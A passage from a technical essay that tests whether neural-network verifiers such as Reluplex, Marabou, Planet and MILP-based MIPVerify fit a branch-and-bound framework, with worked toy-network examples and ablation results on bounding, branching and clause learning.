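This is a minor departure, because branch-and-bound solvers for integer programs also use past observations to choose their splits. One common heuristic, pseudo-cost branching, selects the variable that appears to have the largest effect on the objective. Algorithm 1 only needs to store some statistics along with its list of subproblems to cover such rules.

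The second way is through the tableau. When Reluplex splits, both branches start with the current equations and the current assignment. The form of the equations affects which bounds Reluplex can derive, because it derives them from one equation at a time. For example, in the branch of the toy network where a is active, the input s_a of a is at least 0. If the tableau still has its original form, it contains s_b = −x1 − x2, where s_b is the input of b. Since x1 and x2 are each at least −2, this gives only s_b ≤ 4, a bound Reluplex already had, and the branch may need another split unless a later pivot produces a more useful equation. But if an earlier pivot exchanged s_a with x1, the equation becomes s_b = −s_a, which gives s_b ≤ 0 and closes the branch immediately.

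So the same subproblem can lead to trees of different sizes, depending on the pivots that came before it. Unlike in Algorithm 1, bounding in Reluplex depends on more than the subproblem.

Algorithm 1 can still replay the run. Katz and colleagues prove that every tableau in a run has exactly the same solutions as the original one, so any bound that Reluplex derives from an equation follows from the subproblem's constraints, whatever form the equations take. A bounding function that solved a linear program for the largest possible s_b would find 0 in both cases. With such a function, Algorithm 1 can close every branch that Reluplex closes, although it can't reproduce the cases in which Reluplex missed a bound because of the tableau's form.

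Carrying the tableau along also lets rounding errors build up over millions of pivots, because Reluplex uses floating-point numbers for speed. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 pivots and rebuilt the tableau from the original equations if it exceeded 10^−6. Most experiments needed no more than two rebuilds. Albarghouthi writes that this tracking ensures sound results, but Katz and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't guarantee them. The replay argument holds at least in exact arithmetic.

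### Undoing several splits at once

Backjumping, which means undoing several splits at once, is harder to reconcile with Algorithm 1. When derived bounds contradict each other, for example because a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, Reluplex must undo a split, and often it can undo more than one. In an example from Katz and colleagues, Reluplex is eight splits deep when it finds a contradiction that already follows from split 5. It can immediately undo splits 8, 7 and 6, and it skips any halves of those splits that it has not yet examined.

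Algorithm 1 has no corresponding step. It would keep each unexamined half on its list of open subproblems until that half's own bound ruled it out.

However, the contradiction uses only constraints that were already in force after split 5. The subproblem at that point had no solution, and more thorough bounding would have closed it before splits 6, 7 and 8. Each of the dropped halves inherits the contradictory constraints, so a sufficiently strong relaxation would rule it out too. This kind of backjumping makes up for bounds that Reluplex found late, and it passes the earlier test because it never discards a subproblem for a reason that could not come from a bound on that subproblem.

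The test would be harder to pass if Reluplex stored the reason for the contradiction and applied it outside the subtree below split 5. The paper describes no such step and lists "advanced conflict analysis" as future work.

### How large the trees were

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. They often found that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, or roughly 30 along a branch, the derived bounds fixed the phases of all the others.

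Property 1 requires that the score for "clear of conflict" stay below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and timed out on the remaining four. The 41 proofs took 1,522,384 splits, or about 37,000 per network, and the maximum split depth averaged 47. A full binary tree of that depth would have more than 10^14 leaves, so nearly all branches must have closed early. Property 4, which concerns an aircraft directly ahead that is moving away at a lower speed, took only 23,940 splits over 42 networks, with an average maximum depth of 21.

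Repairs alone were seldom enough for realistic false properties, so the example that ended at the root is not typical of harder queries. Reluplex found counterexamples to property 2 on 35 networks, but needed 284,515 splits, about 8,100 per network. The one counterexample to property 8 took 116,697 splits and reached a depth of 69.

These figures look like those of a branch-and-bound search in which bounding does most of the pruning. Katz and colleagues call the derivation of tighter bounds "extremely useful", but they report no runs that omit bound tightening, repairs or backjumping, so their experiments can't show how much each contributed.

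### From repairs to a cost function

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex. In 2022 its developers published a replacement for the repair procedure, in a paper that makes the relation to branch-and-bound much plainer. Wu and colleagues, who include Katz and Barrett, write that complete verifiers "differ primarily in their techniques for bounding and branching". Their search, which is the yes-or-no form of Algorithm 1, solves a convex relaxation, stops if the relaxation has no solution or if the solution satisfies every ReLU, and otherwise splits and repeats.

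The new part is the method for finding counterexamples within a node. For a ReLU with input s and output a, Wu and colleagues define the error as the smaller of a − s, the error if the ReLU is active, and a, the error if it is inactive. They use the triangle relaxation, which includes the constraint a ≥ s that was missing from the published Reluplex calculus. The constraint is essential here because it prevents negative errors, which could cancel positive ones. The sum of the errors, called the sum of infeasibilities, is therefore 0 exactly when every ReLU is correct.

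This sum is hard to minimise directly, but it becomes linear if we choose one of the two expressions for each ReLU, and a linear program can then minimise it. DeepSoI searches over these choices. It picks a ReLU at random, switches its expression and solves the linear program again. It keeps the switch if the minimum falls. If the minimum rises by d, it keeps the switch with probability e^(−10d), so that it can escape local minima. It stops when the minimum is 0, because the solution is then a genuine counterexample. In the experiments, it also stopped after two rejected switches, and the verifier then split.

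We can try this on the toy network with the false property y > −3, so a counterexample must have a + b ≥ 3. The input of a is s = x1 + x2, and the input of b is −s. If the search starts with the active expression for both ReLUs, the cost is (a − s) + (b + s) = a + b, whose minimum is 3. Switching b to its inactive expression changes the cost to (a − s) + b. This has a minimum of 0 at s = 4, a = 4 and b = 0, which corresponds to the real input (2, 2) with y = −4.

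DeepSoI is local search in the reviewer's sense. Wu and colleagues say that proving the absence of a counterexample with it is usually impractical, so they rely on the surrounding search tree for that. They also use the local search to choose splits. Whenever the procedure tries switching a ReLU, it records how much the minimum changed, and the verifier later splits on the ReLU with the largest recent average change. They named this heuristic pseudo-impact by analogy with pseudo-cost branching.

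An ablation on 990 queries, 90 for each of 11 networks, compared these parts with a one-hour limit per query:

| Search within a node | Branching rule | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxation only | Estimated number of bounds a split would tighten | 463 |
| DeepSoI | Same | 711 |
| DeepSoI | Pseudo-impact | 730 |
| Greedy variant of DeepSoI | Pseudo-impact | 721 |

The first two configurations used the same relaxation, bound-tightening method and branching rule, so the gain of 248 solved queries comes from the local search. The new branching rule added only 19. The gain varied by network, with the number of solved queries rising from 2 to 70 on one network for steering an aircraft along a taxiway, while the relaxation alone solved every query on the two traffic-sign networks.

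Bunel and colleagues' framework can accommodate this result, since the search for counterexamples is the upper-bound side of bounding. But they treat that search as a mere heuristic in their account of Reluplex, and in this test it mattered far more than the change of branching rule. The table doesn't separate true properties from false ones. When Wu and colleagues compared their method with ERAN, a verifier based on approximating sets of values, most of their method's advantage was on queries that had a counterexample, where one would expect local search to help.

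### Marabou in 2024

By 2024, DeepSoI had replaced the Reluplex procedure as Marabou's default at each node (Wu, Isac and colleagues, *Marabou 2.0*). Marabou also propagated bounds through the whole network whenever it reached a new node. It could solve the linear programs with either its own simplex engine or an external solver.

Unlike its first version, Marabou now introduces an extra variable for the difference between a ReLU's output and its input, and requires it to be at least 0. This adds the constraint that Bunel and colleagues had attributed to Reluplex. It also turns every split into a change of bounds, since the active phase just means that the difference is at most 0. Marabou therefore no longer needs to add equations when it splits or to save the whole tableau for backtracking. According to the 2024 paper, the change cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half.

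That improvement counts against the strongest version of the explanatory claim, because it came from bookkeeping and didn't change how splits are chosen. Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 of 745 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263, but this broader comparison is harder to interpret because the two versions differ in their bounding, search procedure and data structures.

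Marabou can record proof trees, which test the formal claim more directly. A node may store bounds derived from the ReLUs, but these apply only to its descendants. Wu and colleagues report such proofs for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu queries, with more than 1.46 million leaves in total. Marabou's own checker confirmed over 99.99% of the leaves, and a separate SMT solver confirmed the rest. In these runs, at least, every branch of the search ended with its own contradiction, as Algorithm 1 requires. However, the recording mode supported only some of Marabou's features, and in 2024 the developers were still working on clause learning, which would let a contradiction in one branch rule out parts of another.

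## Does Planet fit, given that a SAT solver runs its search?

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, built Planet by modifying the main search procedure of MiniSat, an open-source SAT solver, and pairing it with GLPK, a free linear programming library. MiniSat chooses ReLU phases, and GLPK checks whether a relaxation of the network still has a solution with those phases. Bunel and colleagues interpret this as branch-and-bound, with MiniSat branching and GLPK bounding. That interpretation fits much of the algorithm, but MiniSat also records why each attempt failed as learned clauses, which affect both which parts of the search Planet skips and which ReLU it splits next.

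### Bounds before the search

Planet first runs interval arithmetic through the network to get a lower limit l and an upper limit u for the input of every ReLU. For each unstable ReLU, it then replaces the equation a = ReLU(s) with three inequalities:

a ≥ 0

a ≥ s

a ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

This is the triangle relaxation, with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU runs along the two lower edges. Any convex region that contains the ReLU's graph must also contain the straight line between the graph's two ends, so no convex relaxation of a single ReLU can be tighter. The error is largest at s = 0, where the relaxation allows a to reach −ul/(u − l). That is 2 for limits of −4 and 4, and 1/2 for limits of −1 and 1.

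Planet tightens the limits before it starts to search, because tighter limits give smaller triangles. It adds the constraint that the property fails, then solves two linear programs for every node, one for its smallest possible value and one for its largest. The smaller triangles may give still tighter limits, so Planet repeats the process. Ehlers stopped when the limits changed by less than 1.0 in total, or after 5,000 updates if every node had been updated at least three times.

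With the added constraint, the limits only have to hold for counterexamples, not for all inputs, so they can be much tighter. For example, in the half of the toy network's input box where x1 is at least 0, s = x1 + x2 lies between −2 and 4. The triangles then give a ≤ 2(s + 2)/3 and b ≤ (4 − s)/3, so a + b ≤ (s + 8)/3. A counterexample to the false property y > −3.5 needs a + b ≥ 3.5, so s must be at least 2.5, which makes a active and b inactive. A second round can use a = s and b = 0, which raises the lower limit on s to 3.5, the exact value.

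This preparation is slow on large networks. Ehlers had to simplify LeNet, a network for recognising handwritten digits, because solving the linear program for just one limit took more than 30 minutes on the original.

For the toy network's original property, y > −5 on the whole box, MiniSat never starts because the preparation already proves it. The upper lines of the two triangles keep y at −4 or above.

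### The search loop

If the relaxation still has a solution, the search begins. Planet gives MiniSat two true-or-false variables for each ReLU, one for each phase, with clauses that require exactly one of them to be true. It then repeats these steps:

1. MiniSat applies unit propagation. If it reaches a contradiction, it learns a clause and backtracks.
2. Planet propagates the nodes' limits through the network to see whether the phases chosen so far force any others. If they do, it passes the forced phases to MiniSat as clauses and returns to step 1.
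3. GLPK solves the relaxation with the constraints for the chosen phases added. If there is no solution, Planet adds a conflict clause and returns to step 1.
4. If there is a solution and every phase is fixed, Planet reports a counterexample, because the linear program is then exact. Otherwise MiniSat picks a variable and sets it to true. A separate SAT check tests whether all the clauses can still hold, and if not, Planet sets the variable to false.

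Planet tracks open subproblems through its clauses instead of a list. Any assignment the clauses don't exclude is still open, and the property holds once no assignment satisfies them all.

(For an active ReLU, Ehlers prints the added constraint as a ≥ s, which the triangle already contains. The algorithm needs a ≤ s, so that the two together force a = s.)

The false property y > −3 illustrates the loop. A counterexample needs a + b ≥ 3, which the relaxation allows. Suppose MiniSat first makes a inactive. Then a = 0, so b must be at least 3 and therefore active. Planet finds this in step 2 without calling GLPK. Every phase is now fixed, and the final linear program has solutions such as (−2, −2), where y = −4.

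Ehlers calls b's phase here an implied phase. Finding implied phases takes time proportional to the size of the network, far less than solving a linear program. Planet can therefore look for them after every decision, much as a SAT solver uses unit propagation. Each implied phase also tightens the next relaxation. Algorithm 1 can reproduce this step by splitting on b and closing the inactive half with an interval bound.

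### Shorter conflict clauses

When GLPK finds no solution, often only a few of the phases that MiniSat chose cause the contradiction. Planet looks for those few using elastic filtering, a method that Chinneck and Dravnieks published in 1991, so that the conflict clause can leave out the rest.

Elastic filtering loosens the constraints of every chosen phase by a slack variable, one per node, so that the linear program has a solution again. GLPK then minimises a weighted sum of the slacks. A large slack suggests that the phase contributed to the contradiction. Planet sets the largest slack to 0, which makes that phase strict again, and re-solves the program, repeating this until no solution remains. The strict phases are then contradictory without the others, so Planet builds the clause from them alone.

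To see this on the toy network, add a third ReLU, c, which reads a separate input x3 and has no effect on y. Suppose Planet is testing y > −3 and MiniSat has made all three ReLUs active. Then a = s and b = −s, which sum to 0, although a counterexample needs at least 3. With slacks, the constraints become:

a ≤ s + t_a

b ≤ −s + t_b

c ≤ x3 + t_c

With equal weights, the smallest possible total slack is 3. GLPK might put all of it on b, with s = 3, a = 3 and b = 0. Planet then sets t_b to 0 and solves again, which moves the slack to a, for example with s = −3, a = 0 and b = 3. Once t_a is also 0, there is no solution, so the clause states that a and b cannot both be active and omits c. If the clause included c, Planet would still have to find the same contradiction with c inactive.

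Ehlers's pseudocode uses the bounds from the preparation phase throughout the search, which helps to keep the clauses short. Bunel and colleagues get tighter bounds in their own verifier, reluBaB, by recomputing them all after every split. But a triangle computed after a split may be valid only on that side of the split. A clause derived from it would then have to include the split as a condition, and so would rule out less elsewhere in the search. This is a reason to accept looser bounds that applies only to verifiers that learn clauses.

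### Learning from a relaxation that has a solution

If the linear program has a solution, Planet also uses the one that GLPK finds. It has GLPK minimise the sum of the outputs of all ReLUs whose phases are still open. (The printed formula has a minus sign, but the surrounding explanation only makes sense for a minimum.) Lower outputs tend to lie on the lower edges of the triangles, where they match the ReLU's true output.

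At the root of the search for a counterexample to y > −3, the smallest value of a + b is 3. So a and b cannot both be inactive, and Planet can learn the clause "a is active or b is active" without first reaching a contradiction.

Suppose GLPK returns the solution s = 3, a = 3, b = 0. Both outputs are correct for their inputs, with a active and b inactive. Planet stores this combination in a cache of choices that the relaxation allows. If MiniSat later makes either or both of these choices, Planet doesn't need to call GLPK again.

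This solution is already a genuine counterexample, with y = −3, but the published loop reports a counterexample only after MiniSat has fixed every phase. Bunel and colleagues are right that Planet has no way to stop early when it finds a solution, but they don't mention that Planet uses an objective meant to reduce the ReLU errors. DeepSoI, the local search that Wu and colleagues later added to Marabou, has the same aim but measures the errors more accurately. Planet's sum of outputs equals the total error only when the inputs of the open ReLUs are at most 0.

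Both techniques largely fit the branch-and-bound reading. The cache reduces the number of linear programs to solve but never discards a subproblem. The new clause excludes only the case where both outputs are 0. The relaxation of that case has no solution, so Algorithm 1 could also exclude it by bounding.

### How Planet chooses the next ReLU

Published descriptions of Planet conflict on its branching rule. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* states that Planet has no heuristic for choosing which phase variable to split on. The 2020 journal version repeats this and uses it to contrast Planet with the paper's new heuristic. However, Ehlers's description of the algorithm attributes the choice to "the SAT solver's variable selection heuristics".

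*An Extensible SAT-solver*, by MiniSat's developers Eén and Sörensson, describes MiniSat's heuristic. Each variable has a score called its activity. When MiniSat records a conflict clause, it raises the activity of each variable in the clause. After the conflict, it multiplies all activities by a constant below 1, so older conflicts gradually lose influence. At the next decision, it picks the unassigned variable with the highest activity. Debian's copy of the MiniSat source file *Solver.cc* sets the constant to 0.95 and disables random choices by default. With that constant, a conflict's contribution falls below half its original value after 14 further conflicts.

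In the example with the third ReLU, the conflict clause raises the activity of the variables for a and b but not for c, so MiniSat will tend to branch on a and b before c. Elastic filtering influences this choice, because a clause that also included c could have raised c's activity. Since Planet has a separate variable for each phase and tries the value true first, the activity scores can also determine which phase it explores first.

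The disagreement probably comes from Ehlers's remark, in the paper's conclusion, that Planet does not yet use "specialized heuristics" for choosing phases. The remark is correct, because MiniSat's scores take no account of the network's weights, its layers or the width of a ReLU's triangle, and they give no guidance before the first conflict. But the scores are still a general heuristic, so the statement by Bunel and colleagues is wrong as it stands.

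Like Reluplex's repair counts, activities depend on the history of the search, and Algorithm 1 could store them in the same way. Computing them is harder, because MiniSat updates them using the variables that caused each failure, and a bound alone doesn't identify those variables. This also complicates any test of the explanatory claim, since removing conflict analysis from Planet would change the branching rule as well as the pruning. A cleaner experiment would let MiniSat learn clauses, use them to update the activities, and then discard them. Comparing that version with the original would isolate the effect of pruning with clauses.

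### Can Algorithm 1 replay a run of Planet?

*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) summarises Planet's search as fixing ReLU phases and backtracking when the constraints become unsatisfiable. This summary omits Planet's clauses, and the part of the search it describes is branch-and-bound on phases.

Even a clause that comes directly from an infeasible linear program fits branch-and-bound. If GLPK finds that a and b cannot both be active, the relaxation of every subproblem in which both are active is also infeasible, because fixing more phases only adds constraints. Planet skips these subproblems without solving their linear programs, whereas Algorithm 1 would solve them and get the same result.

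But MiniSat also combines clauses. Consider a network with ReLUs f, g and h, where the relaxation cannot rule out "f active" by itself, but can rule it out once g has either phase. A run might go like this:

1. MiniSat makes h active, then f active, then g active. GLPK finds no solution, and elastic filtering shows that h is irrelevant. Planet learns that f and g cannot both be active.
2. MiniSat undoes the choice for g, and unit propagation makes g inactive. GLPK again finds no solution, and h is again irrelevant. Planet learns that f cannot be active while g is inactive.
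3. The two clauses together rule out "f active" whatever g does. MiniSat records this as a clause of its own and jumps back past the choices for f and h, to the top of the search. From then on f is inactive everywhere.

Planet has now discarded the subproblem "h inactive, f active" without examining it. The relaxation of that subproblem may well have a solution, since the contradiction appears only after a split on g. Planet therefore need not have discarded it because of a bound on that subproblem. Such a step refutes the formal claim on the stricter reading of bounding.

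Algorithm 1 can still reach the same verdict. If it splits on h first, it must split on f and g in both halves, repeating work that Planet did once. In this small example, it could avoid the repetition by splitting on f first. Whether every network has a good order of splits is a question about proof length.

Restarts are another obstacle. MiniSat periodically undoes all its decisions and starts again, so that it doesn't get stuck in an unproductive part of the search. Algorithm 1 cannot undo a split. One could replay only the search after the last restart, but some of its branches may close because of clauses that Planet learned earlier, which Ehlers deliberately keeps. Describing Planet's search order as simply working through what remains omits both restarts and backjumping.

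MiniSat periodically deletes learned clauses that have played little part in recent conflicts, because a large store of clauses slows down unit propagation. It may later repeat work that a deleted clause would have saved. Eén and Sörensson describe the right balance as delicate, with some problems suited to a large store and others to a small one.

Reusing clauses also makes numerical errors more serious. If rounding leads a branch-and-bound verifier to declare a subproblem infeasible by mistake, it drops that subproblem. A clause learned from the same mistake can affect every later branch. Planet computes in double precision, and its only correction for rounding is a safety margin of 0.0001 when it compares values. Ehlers saw no disagreement between Planet's verdicts and those of the SMT solver Yices, which uses exact arithmetic. That is reassuring for his benchmarks but does not guarantee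 correct results on others.

### How much did the clauses help?

Ehlers reports that elastic filtering made the conflict clauses much shorter, but he gives no running times with filtering or clause learning switched off. He suspects that the method SMT solvers use to find contradictory constraints, which takes less computation, suits these problems less well. He bases this on Yices, which uses that method and remained slower than Planet even after he gave it Planet's relaxation. He acknowledges that the comparison is somewhat skewed because exact arithmetic slows Yices down. It therefore can't isolate the effect of elastic filtering.

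His tests on the simplified digit network give some indication of when the search struggles. He asked for an image whose score for the digit 2 exceeds every other score by a given margin:

| Required margin | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Image found | 4 min 25 s |
| 30 | Image found | 32 min 35 s |
| 35 | No answer | Stopped after 4 hours |
| 50 | Proved impossible | 4 min 41 s |

The hardest query was for a margin between those Planet could achieve and the one it could rule out. Ehlers saw a similar pattern when he tested whether small changes to an image of a 3 could make the network classify it as a 4. He left the pixels near the border unchanged. When every other pixel could change by up to 8% of the colour range, Planet proved in under two minutes that the network would never classify the image as a 4. With a 12% limit, it ran for four hours without an answer.

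During the 12% run, Planet was learning long conflict clauses, which Ehlers took as a sign of a difficult problem. A clause with 30 ReLU phases excludes only one in 2^30 of the possible combinations, so it is unlikely to help in branches far from the one that produced it. When most clauses are that long, Planet differs from Algorithm 1 in principle, but learning clauses helps it little.

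## Is MILP verification only branch-and-bound with a linear relaxation?

A MILP verifier writes the network and the property as a mixed-integer program and leaves nearly all the searching to a general-purpose solver such as Gurobi. Bunel and colleagues treat the combination as branch-and-bound, in which the solver splits on the 0/1 variables and bounds each part with a linear relaxation. The solver's main loop does work this way, but developers have added many other techniques around it, some of which carry information from one branch to another, as Planet's clauses do.

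### Eliminating the 0/1 variable

For a ReLU whose input s lies between any limits l < 0 and u > 0, the big-M encoding from earlier becomes:

a ≥ 0

a ≥ s

a ≤ uδ

a ≤ s − l(1 − δ)

δ is 0 or 1

*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that some δ satisfies the constraints if and only if a = ReLU(s).

Letting δ take any value from 0 to 1 gives Planet's triangle relaxation for any l and u, as it did for the toy network's limits. Multiplying a ≤ uδ by −l and a ≤ s − l(1 − δ) by u, then adding the results, cancels the δ terms and leaves (u − l)a ≤ u(s − l), which is the triangle's upper line. The relaxation is no tighter than the triangle, because δ = (s − l)/(u − l) satisfies both constraints at every point of it. A solver given the big-M encoding therefore starts with the same relaxation as Planet.

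On the toy network, the solver therefore gets Planet's bound of −4 and proves y > −5 at the root. The solution it finds there may be one that no real input produces, such as s = 0 with a = b = 2 and both δ's equal to 1/2.

Several early MILP verifiers used a single constant M, the larger of −l and u, in place of both limits. This keeps the encoding exact but loosens the relaxation. If s lies between −1 and 4, the triangle allows a to reach 0.8 at s = 0, while M = 4 allows 2.

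### What MIPVerify does before the solver starts

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) introduced MIPVerify, the best-known MILP verifier, to test image classifiers. It searches for an adversarial example, a slightly changed version of a given image that the network labels differently. Most of its work goes into finding good values for the bounds l and u.

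MIPVerify first bounds each ReLU's input with interval arithmetic. If these bounds show that the ReLU is stable, the ReLU needs no 0/1 variable. Otherwise, MIPVerify computes tighter bounds by linear programming. The first layer never needs linear programs, because interval bounds are exact when the inputs vary independently. Some earlier verifiers solved a MILP for every bound, which gives the tightest bounds possible but can take exponential time in deep layers.

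MIPVerify also computes these limits only for the permitted changes to the image at hand. If we check the toy network only for inputs within 0.5 of (1, 1), s lies between 1 and 3, so a is active, b is inactive, and the mixed-integer program becomes an ordinary linear program. Limits for the whole box would have left both ReLUs unstable. MIPVerify also uses limits on the output scores to drop any label whose highest possible score is below another label's lowest.

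Tjeng and colleagues removed these optimisations one at a time on a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, where each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Removed | Mean time for limits | Mean time in solver | Nodes, mean | Nodes, median | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 1.91 | 0 | 0 |
| Intervals before linear programs | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 1.91 | 0 | 0 |
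| Limits specific to the image | 1.49 s, plus 3,593 s once | 56.47 s | 649.63 | 65 | 0.47% |
| Separate l and u (one M instead) | 4,465.11 s | 133.03 s | 1,279.06 | 105 | 3.00% |

The solver settled the question without branching (zero nodes) for more than 95% of the images, and the full version spent about 98% of its time computing limits. On this network, MIPVerify was therefore a bounding method that occasionally branched. Using one M made it about 1,300 times slower overall, which supports the explanatory claim because the change affects only bounding. Most of the extra time was spent before the main search, probably because loose limits in early layers leave more linear programs to solve in later ones.

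Tjeng and colleagues determined the exact adversarial error of this classifier in about ten hours on eight processors, finding adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proving the rest robust. They also checked a colour-image classifier with 107,496 ReLUs, of which an average of 1,906 were unstable, and the solver reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the images. A network with 500 ReLUs, of which 298 were unstable, was much harder to verify, and the solver timed out on about 16% of the images.

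Verification time also depended on the training method. Two networks with the same 4,804-ReLU architecture but different training had on average 121 and 546 unstable ReLUs, and took 3.5 and 136 seconds per image to verify. Like the large colour-image network, both were trained with methods designed to make networks robust, so the 100,000-ReLU result is little evidence that MILP can verify ordinary networks of that size.

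### Feasibility or optimisation?

In an appendix, Bunel and colleagues compare ways of formulating the verification problem for Gurobi. They compute the bounds l and u with either interval arithmetic or Planet's relaxation, and use either separate limits or a single M. Gurobi either checks whether a counterexample exists or minimises the output and stops at the first negative value.

On the ACAS Xu networks, interval bounds made the solver much slower than bounds from Planet's relaxation, and using one M also slowed it. On a shallow network that predicts vehicle collisions, the solver was fast enough, but the feasibility versions returned false counterexamples. They stopped at the first solution they found with an output of 0, and some of these solutions did not match any real run of the network. Minimising the output avoided these errors.

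In exact arithmetic the two questions are equivalent, and the branch-and-bound reading of feasibility solvers relies on this. MILP solvers, however, accept a δ that is almost a whole number. With a tolerance of 0.00001 and u = 4, an "inactive" ReLU can output 0.00004, which rarely matters, but with u = 100,000 it can output 1. The tutorial *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the constants must be large enough to make the encoding correct, but that making them too large causes numerical trouble. Many solvers accept conditional constraints of the form "if δ = 0, then a ≤ 0" instead and choose the constants themselves.

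### Inside the solver

*Computational Mixed-Integer Programming* (Gleixner, 2018) describes the core loop of the open-source solver SCIP, which is Algorithm 1 with a linear relaxation for bounding. If all the δ's in a relaxation's solution are whole numbers, the solution is feasible for the original MILP and may improve the upper bound.

The additions fit Algorithm 1 to varying degrees:

| Component | What it does | Place in Algorithm 1 |
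|---|---|---|
| Presolve | Simplifies the program and tightens limits before the search | Bounding, at the root |
| Propagation | Derives new limits from existing ones in each subproblem | Bounding |
| Primal heuristics | Search for good genuine solutions | Bounding, on the upper side |
| Branching by estimated gain | Splits the variable expected to raise the lower bound most | Branching rule |
| Node selection | Chooses the next subproblem | Search order |
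| Warm-started dual simplex | Starts each linear program from the parent's solution | None, but leaves the bounds unchanged |
| Cutting planes | Add inequalities that remove fractional solutions | Bounding, though branches can share them |
| Conflict analysis | Turns a failed subproblem into a constraint | None; shares information between branches |
| Symmetry handling | Skips subproblems equivalent to others | None; compares subproblems |

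Presolve can tighten a loose encoding. If the encoding contains a ≤ 100δ and the solver can show that a never exceeds 4, it replaces the 100 with 4. This restores the triangle's upper line without using anything specific to neural networks.

Propagation also reproduces Planet's implied phases. In the search for a counterexample to y > −3, making a inactive forces b to be at least 3, as before. The constraint b ≤ 4δ_b then requires δ_b ≥ 3/4, and since δ_b is a whole number, it must be 1.

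A primal heuristic could finish the toy problem even if we wanted the exact minimum. It might start from the fractional solution, where both δ's are 1/2, round δ_a up and δ_b down, and solve again. That yields the input (2, 2) with y = −4, which equals the lower bound, so the search ends at the root.

Estimating the gain from a split takes more effort. A solver can test a candidate variable by solving the linear programs for both halves, or it can use the pseudo-costs mentioned earlier, which average past gains from anywhere in the tree. Either way, it uses the estimate only to choose a split, never to discard a subproblem. Gleixner notes that splitting on general inequalities can give smaller trees than splitting on single variables, but it makes the linear programs slower to solve and leaves far more splits to choose from. Solvers therefore split on single variables by default. In a network's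 encoding these are the δ's, so solvers branch on ReLU phases. Tjeng and colleagues suggest splitting the input region outside the solver, which gives two separate MILPs with fewer unstable ReLUs in each.

Warm starts help because fixing δ_a changes only one limit in the linear program. The multipliers that proved the parent's lower bound therefore still prove a valid bound for the child. The dual simplex method improves these multipliers step by step and often needs only a few pivots to reach the child's own bound. In Bunel and colleagues' tests on ACAS Xu, Gurobi took 0.017 seconds per node, against 1.69 seconds for their verifier reluBaB. However, reluBaB also recomputed every limit at every node, so warm starts explain at most part of the gap. Like Marabou's improved bookkeeping, warm starts can change speed without changing the bounds, splits or search order.

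Symmetry handling conflicts with the formal claim, although it probably matters little in practice. Swapping x1 and x2 leaves the toy network unchanged, so a solver that detects this may impose x1 ≥ x2 and ignore the other half of the box. It does this without computing a bound for that half, because any counterexample there would have a mirror image in the half it keeps. Trained networks seldom have exact symmetries of this kind.

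### Why "branch-and-cut" is the better name

To generate cutting planes, a solver solves the relaxation and checks whether the solution is fractional. If it is, the solver looks for an inequality that this solution violates but every feasible solution of the MILP satisfies. It adds the inequality to the relaxation, solves it again, and repeats these steps.

Such cuts can tighten the triangle because it is based only on the limits on a ReLU's input, s. Tjeng and colleagues point out that the big-M relaxation is the tightest possible given only those limits. If s is a weighted sum of variables that have their own limits, the limits on those variables allow further constraints.

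Suppose we want an upper bound on a + x1 − x2 in the toy network, where the true maximum is 4. The triangle gives a ≤ (x1 + x2 + 4)/2, which allows a = 2 at the corner (2, −2), where the network gives a = 0, so the resulting bound is 6. Adding the cut a ≤ x2 + 2 lowers the bound to 4, because a + x1 − x2 is then at most x1 + 2, and x1 is at most 2. The cut holds throughout the box because an active a equals x1 + x2, which is at most x2 + 2, while an inactive a is 0 and x2 + 2 is never negative. Splitting on a would give the same bound but would require two subproblems.

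A cut like this tightens the relaxation, so it counts as bounding. But a solver may find a cut in one subproblem and then use it in others, if it derived the cut only from constraints that hold everywhere. The bound on a subproblem can then depend on which other subproblems the solver has already visited, which Algorithm 1 doesn't allow.

To make the formal claim testable, we excluded bounding functions that solve the whole problem by themselves, but cuts make that exclusion hard to apply. Gomory showed in 1958 that cuts alone can solve integer programs in finitely many steps, without branching. There is no natural threshold between a solver that adds a few cuts per node, which is clearly still doing branch-and-bound, and one that adds cuts until nothing is left to split, which is not. "Branch-and-cut" is a more exact term because it names both techniques.

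### Conflict analysis with inequalities

Before conflict analysis reached MILP, solvers commonly discarded infeasible subproblems without learning from them. *Conflict Analysis in Mixed Integer Programming* (Achterberg 2005; journal version 2007) adapted the technique from SAT. According to SCIP's documentation, the solver builds a graph of the changes it has made to variables' limits, with arrows from each change to those it caused, ending in the contradiction. It then looks for a small set of changes that separates the branching decisions from the contradiction. The limits set by these changes can't all hold together, so any solution must violate at least one of them.

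Suppose again that we are testing y > −3, and the subproblem with a and b both active fails. Planet would record the clause that a and b cannot both be active. A MILP solver can write this as δ_a + δ_b ≤ 1 and add it to the linear relaxation. The 0/1 variables thus let the relaxation use a condition of the form "this phase or that one", which it could not use directly without them.

The solver can also derive the inequality directly from the failed linear program. A counterexample needs a + b ≥ 3. Adding a ≤ s + 4(1 − δ_a) and b ≤ −s + 4(1 − δ_b) gives 3 ≤ 8 − 4(δ_a + δ_b), so δ_a + δ_b ≤ 5/4. The sum is a whole number, so δ_a + δ_b ≤ 1. Without the rounding step, this method is called dual-proof analysis in *Cut-based Conflict Analysis in Mixed Integer Programming* (Mexi, Berthold and colleagues, 2024). It takes its multipliers from the linear program in one step and needs no graph.

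Inequalities also help with the run of Planet that refuted the formal claim. In that run, Planet learned that f and g cannot both be active, and that f cannot be active while g is inactive. These facts can be written as δ_f + δ_g ≤ 1 and δ_f ≤ δ_g, which together give δ_f ≤ 1/2. If a solver later reaches a subproblem with f active, so that δ_f = 1, the relaxation has no solution. Ordinary bounding then closes the case that MiniSat ruled out by deduction.

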